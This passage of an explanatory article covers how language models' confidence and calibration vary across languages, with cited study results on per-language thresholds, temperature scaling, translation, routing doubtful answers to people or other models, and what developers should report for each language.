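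Tamil was the worst case. The English threshold gave an average accuracy of 92.6% across all 13 languages. Thresholds strict enough to restore 95% accuracy accepted an average of 73% of answers, compared with 85% in English.

### Adjusting the threshold or the probabilities

To set a threshold for Tamil, a developer needs Tamil questions with marked answers. Du and colleagues' thresholds gave an average accuracy on new questions of 93.7% with 50 marked answers per language, 94.7% with 200 and 94.9% with 500, so most of the benefit came from the first 200.

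These averages hide how often individual thresholds miss their target. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, set thresholds for three commercial models in 51 languages, aiming for at most 5% errors among accepted answers. About half of the thresholds had error rates above 5% on new questions, as we should expect when a threshold only just meets the limit on the questions used to choose it.

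A developer who wants more assurance can require a threshold to pass a statistical test. For example, a threshold passes at 90% confidence if it accepts 45 marked answers and all of them are correct, because a model with a 5% error rate would get 45 right in a row just under 10% of the time (0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.099). If no threshold passes, the developer sends every request to a person. With 300 marked answers per language, Yao and colleagues found a passing threshold in 63% of trials for one model and 55% for another. For the third model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, they found one in only 18% of trials, even with 500 marked answers per language.

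#### Temperature scaling

Developers can also correct the probabilities themselves. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides all of a model's scores by one number before turning them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zₖ is the score for option k, and T is the temperature. A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. With two options and T = 2, for example, a confidence of 90% becomes 75%. The developer chooses the T that best fits a set of marked answers.

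Temperature scaling doesn't change which option scores highest, so accuracy stays the same. It also preserves the order of answers by confidence when there are two options. With more options, the order can shift slightly because it depends on how the remaining probability is divided. Temperature scaling therefore can't restore lost discrimination. It also does little for an application that already has a suitable threshold for each language, since the application will accept nearly the same answers. It is more useful when people read the probabilities or compare them between languages.

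The table shows Du and colleagues' results, averaged over the 13 languages other than English. They calculated ECE by pooling all the answers in each language.

| Marked answers used to choose the temperature | ECE, all 25 models | Overconfidence, all 25 models (points) | ECE, two Qwen3.5 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original probabilities) | 4.1% | +2.7 | 4.8% |
| 500 in English | 3.8% | −2.1 | 13.6% |
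| 50 in the same language | 4.1% | +0.2 | 9.7% |
| 200 in the same language | 3.2% | 0.0 | 9.1% |
| 500 in the same language | 2.9% | 0.0 | 8.9% |

On average, using 50 marked answers removed most of the overconfidence but did not lower ECE, while using 500 lowered ECE by just under a third. The English temperature overcorrected and left the models underconfident, but average ECE was still slightly below the original. In Tamil, it reduced ECE from 5.0% to 3.9%.

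For the two Qwen3.5 models, however, the English temperature nearly tripled ECE, and temperatures chosen in the language being tested also made it worse. Du and colleagues conclude that no single temperature helps these models. This may be because the models are overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others, so making every answer more or less confident corrects some errors and worsens others. A developer should therefore check a new temperature on marked answers that were not used to choose it.

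To improve discrimination, a developer has to change something other than the threshold or temperature, such as the model, the layers used to estimate confidence (as LACE does) or the language of the input.

### More errors or less service

A threshold can also fail by sending too many right answers to a person. Yao and colleagues gave the three commercial models 1,000 requests to a voice assistant in each of 51 languages, and had them choose what the user wanted from 59 options. The threshold was 90% in every language. For "hey siri what's the time", gpt-6-luna chose the right option in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with probabilities of 98%, 52% and 30%, so only the English answer cleared the threshold.

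The table shows what happened to gpt-6-luna's answers per 1,000 requests, calculated from the published percentages and rounded to the nearest ten.

| Outcome | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and right | 560 | 340 |
| Accepted but wrong | 30 | 20 |
| Sent to a person, although right | 220 | 320 |
| Sent to a person, and wrong | 190 | 320 |

Swahili speakers received slightly fewer wrong answers than English speakers, but the application handled far fewer of their requests automatically. Lower accuracy explains only part of this gap in automation. Among requests that a model got right in both English and another language, the English version cleared the threshold more often, by an average of 8.6 to 11.7 points depending on the model.

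ECE did not reveal this in gpt-6-luna. Yao and colleagues detected no difference in the model's ECE between English and any other language. A model can be well calibrated in two languages and still be confident less often in one of them. Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues (2026), in *Does System One Transfer?*, found a related problem with Jev, a commercial model, in Indonesia's regional languages. Its ECE was no higher in them than in Indonesian, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well. A threshold therefore removed fewer errors for each answer it rejected.

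Whether speakers of a language get more errors or less service depends on the task as well as the threshold. When Yao and colleagues used the same 90% threshold for judging whether one sentence follows from another, gpt-6-luna's accepted answers were wrong most often in Urdu, at 29%. Setting a separate threshold for each language doesn't remove the inequality. With thresholds set for 5% errors on the voice requests, the share of answers the models accepted was still 17 to 19 percentage points higher in English than the average for the other languages.

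If a developer keeps the English confidence threshold for a language like Tamil, more of the model's mistakes reach users. A stricter threshold catches many of those mistakes, but users have to wait while people review the answers, and the operator has to pay for more reviewers. If too few reviewers read Tamil, the wait could be long.

### Translating the request first

Translating a request into English before the model sees it can improve both accuracy and confidence. Yao and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini to translate all the voice requests and kept the 90% threshold. Among requests that a model got right in both languages, the gap between the languages in how often requests cleared the threshold fell from 8.6–11.7 percentage points to 0.8–1.4. With gpt-6-luna, the share of Swahili requests accepted rose from 36% to 58%, almost the same as in English (59%).

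This test could favour translation, because the requests were originally in English and translating them back might just recover the original wording. About 18% of the translations matched the English exactly, apart from details such as punctuation. But translation still narrowed the gap when the researchers left those out, and when they used only the half least like the original.

They also tested requests that native speakers had written in African languages, both in the original and after machine translation into English. In five of these languages, requests that the models got right in both versions cleared the confidence threshold 13 to 32 percentage points more often in English. With translation, gpt-6-luna's accuracy rose from 84% to 89%, and the share of requests accepted rose from 60% to 78%.

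Some inequality remained after translation. Khmer had the lowest share of accepted voice requests in all three models, between 45% and 60%. With thresholds set for 5% errors, English was still 7 to 14 points above the average language. This gap had clearly narrowed in two of the models, which suggests that translation did more than raise their overall confidence. In gpt-6-luna, the change was too uncertain to call an improvement. Its error rate on accepted Swahili requests also rose from 5.8% to 7.1%, so an operator should check the threshold again after adding translation.

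Fadli and colleagues got worse results from machine translation. They used a smaller translation model to turn sentences in regional languages into Indonesian, then asked Jev to identify the sentiment or emotion. Accuracy fell in 6 of the 13 combinations of test and language, but rose by 11.7 points in Buginese, where Jev was weakest. Giving Jev the original Indonesian sentences instead of the Buginese versions raised accuracy by 37.2 points, so a perfect translation would have helped far more.

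Translation therefore seems most useful when the model understands the original language poorly and the translator understands it fairly well. Both may do poorly in a language with very little text. The two studies tested models on short requests and sentiment, which depend less on local knowledge than many questions people ask a chatbot.

### Sending doubtful answers to another model

An application can send low-confidence answers to a larger model instead of a person. This costs less, but the larger model may also be wrong, and the low-confidence answers may not be the ones it would improve.

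Hossen and colleagues pooled questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu, ranked them by a small model's confidence, and sent the half it was least confident about to a larger model. Accuracy was 1.4 to 4.7 points higher than with a random half on reading comprehension, and 2.5 to 5.6 points higher on topic classification. On knowledge and reasoning, choosing by confidence did not clearly help in two of the three model families. Even among the fifth of answers with the highest confidence, the small models were wrong 63% to 86% of the time.

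Ranking questions from all the languages together also meant that a smaller share of questions went to the larger model in some languages than in others. In the most unequal case, the shares differed by 30 points. Sending the same share in each language removed this difference and changed overall accuracy by less than a point in every test.

English speakers most often had the least access to the larger model. On average, it received 44% of the English questions and 51% to 53% of those in each other language. English accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 62.5% when each language had an equal share, but was the highest of the four languages under either rule. Bangla had the least access in three of the nine tests and Urdu in one, so a developer can't assume that the same language will always have the least access.

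The second model doesn't have to be larger if it makes different mistakes. Fadli and colleagues sent the 30% of emotion judgements Jev was least confident about to IndoBERT, a small model they had trained on about 3,000 labelled sentences in each regional language. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Jev scored 0.63 alone, IndoBERT 0.65 and the combination 0.68. Training IndoBERT required much more labelled data than setting a threshold does, but unlike a new threshold, it added information that Jev lacked.

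### Checking an answer without seeing probabilities

As Terranova and colleagues note, many commercial services don't provide a model's probabilities even to developers. A user can still ask again in another language, compare the answers, or ask the model how sure it is. Each check can catch some errors, but all three can fail on the same question.

#### Asking in the dominant language

Asking again in English, in a new conversation, can recover a fact that the model fails to recall in another language, such as Yoruba. But the user needs either a good translator or enough English to ask the question and judge the reply. People who can't use English well may therefore be least able to check the answers they get in their own language.

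English can also be the worse choice for questions about local life. In *CulturALL* (2026), a test of everyday tasks set in particular cultures, one model's accuracy was about 8% lower when it received English translations instead of the original prompts. The researchers suspect that translation loses some cultural context. *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' accuracy on questions about Indonesian culture was 15.7 points higher in Indonesian than in English. The advantage was smaller in languages with less training text, and models with little or no Persian training answered questions about Iranian culture better in English.

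A question about local events is therefore worth asking in the local language too, if the model handles that language reasonably well. Many such facts may not be in English text at all, as with most of the non-English questions in *MSQA*. If the answer matters, a local news site or official source is better evidence than either reply.

#### Comparing the answers

Conflicting answers usually indicate a mistake, but the right answer to some questions, such as which number to call in an emergency, depends on where the user lives. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) points out that researchers often assume medical answers should match across languages without testing this. One multilingual test used Spanish doctors' answers as the standard for every language, without consulting doctors elsewhere. If users state their country in both conversations,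 the model doesn't have to guess it from the language.

Agreement is less informative, because a model can make the same mistake in both languages. To avoid rewarding this in tests, *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) takes only the claims that a model judges correctly in English and measures how many it also judges correctly in another language. Users can't do the same, because they don't know which English answers are right.

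#### Asking how sure the model is

A stated percentage is usually the weakest of these checks. It was the worst-calibrated of the four measures that Terranova and colleagues compared, and it can change with how the request is worded. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested five Qwen2.5 models and found that slightly different prompts produced percentages that barely correlated. The percentages also had a deceptively low expected calibration error (ECE), because they clustered around the model's overall accuracy without separating right answers from wrong ones. Agreement between repeated answers had a higher ECE but about twice the discrimination.

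Other studies found stated confidence more useful. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence helped identify wrong answers in both models tested. Agreement was a poor substitute because the models often repeated the same error. Fadli and colleagues found that the probabilities stated by recent Claude and GPT models ranked sentiment judgements in regional languages well, partly because the models were highly accurate and left fewer errors to rank.

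Stated confidence may also fail on local questions, where asking in English helps least. *Beyond Calibration* compared English trivia, the same trivia in Marathi, and 201 questions that native speakers wrote about local events using Marathi news. The table shows two models' stated confidence before and after answering.

| Model and time of rating | ECE, English trivia | ECE, translated trivia | ECE, local questions | AUROC, English trivia | AUROC, local questions |
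|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, before | 19.5% | 20.5% | 42.1% | 56.7% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5.4, after | 19.4% | 18.9% | 28.7% | 60.6% | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, before | 7.1% | 12.2% | 37.8% | 65.6% | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, after | 7.7% | 12.2% | 25.5% | 70.3% | 61.6% |

Calibration changed little when the researchers translated the trivia, at least for GPT-5.4, but was much worse on the local questions. They warn that the two sets of questions also differ in other ways, so local content alone may not explain the gap. In English, GPT-5.4's stated confidence was barely better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. A user who wants a confidence percentage should ask for it after the model has answered, and should not skip other checks because the number is high.

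### What developers should report for each language

A single accuracy figure for each language doesn't show how far users can trust a model's confidence. Du and colleagues recommend that leaderboards also report calibration by language. Yao and colleagues add the share of answers that clear the threshold in use, and Ghosh and colleagues' results show why calibration needs a measure of discrimination beside it. Together with the evidence on abstention, this suggests reporting the following for each language:

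- **Accuracy** when the model has to answer every question.
- **Calibration**, with ECE and the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so that readers can see whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.
- **Discrimination**, such as AUROC, with a margin of error.
- **Right and wrong abstentions**, as four counts like those in the table for gpt-6-luna: right answers given, wrong answers given, right answers withheld and wrong answers withheld.

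The last item requires an answer even when the model would normally decline. A developer can get this answer by asking again and requiring a best guess. Questions with no answer need to be counted separately, because declining to answer them is always right.

Researchers should also state where their questions came from. Tests translated by a language model can make the loss outside English look too small, so Du and colleagues recommend checking models on questions written or translated by people. Human translations need checking too, because *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found mistakes in a human-translated set of mathematics problems. In one problem, "every second glass" costs 60% of the full price in English, but the German version gives the discount on each additional glass, so a model that solved the German problem correctly would be marked wrong.

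Questions written separately in each language can cover local knowledge, but their differences make it hard to compare languages. *MultiLoKo* (2025) has 500 questions written from scratch for each of 31 languages, with human and machine translations into English. It also has English questions translated into the other languages. A developer can use it to test local knowledge, compare results on the same question in two languages, and measure how the choice of human or machine translation affects those results.

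The number of test questions also matters. With 100 questions and an accuracy of 90%, the margin of error is about 6 points either way, which is larger than the average loss that Du and colleagues found outside English. With 1,000 questions, it is about 2 points. Measuring discrimination can require an even larger test when a model is usually right, because 100 questions at 90% accuracy yield only ten mistakes to compare with the correct answers.
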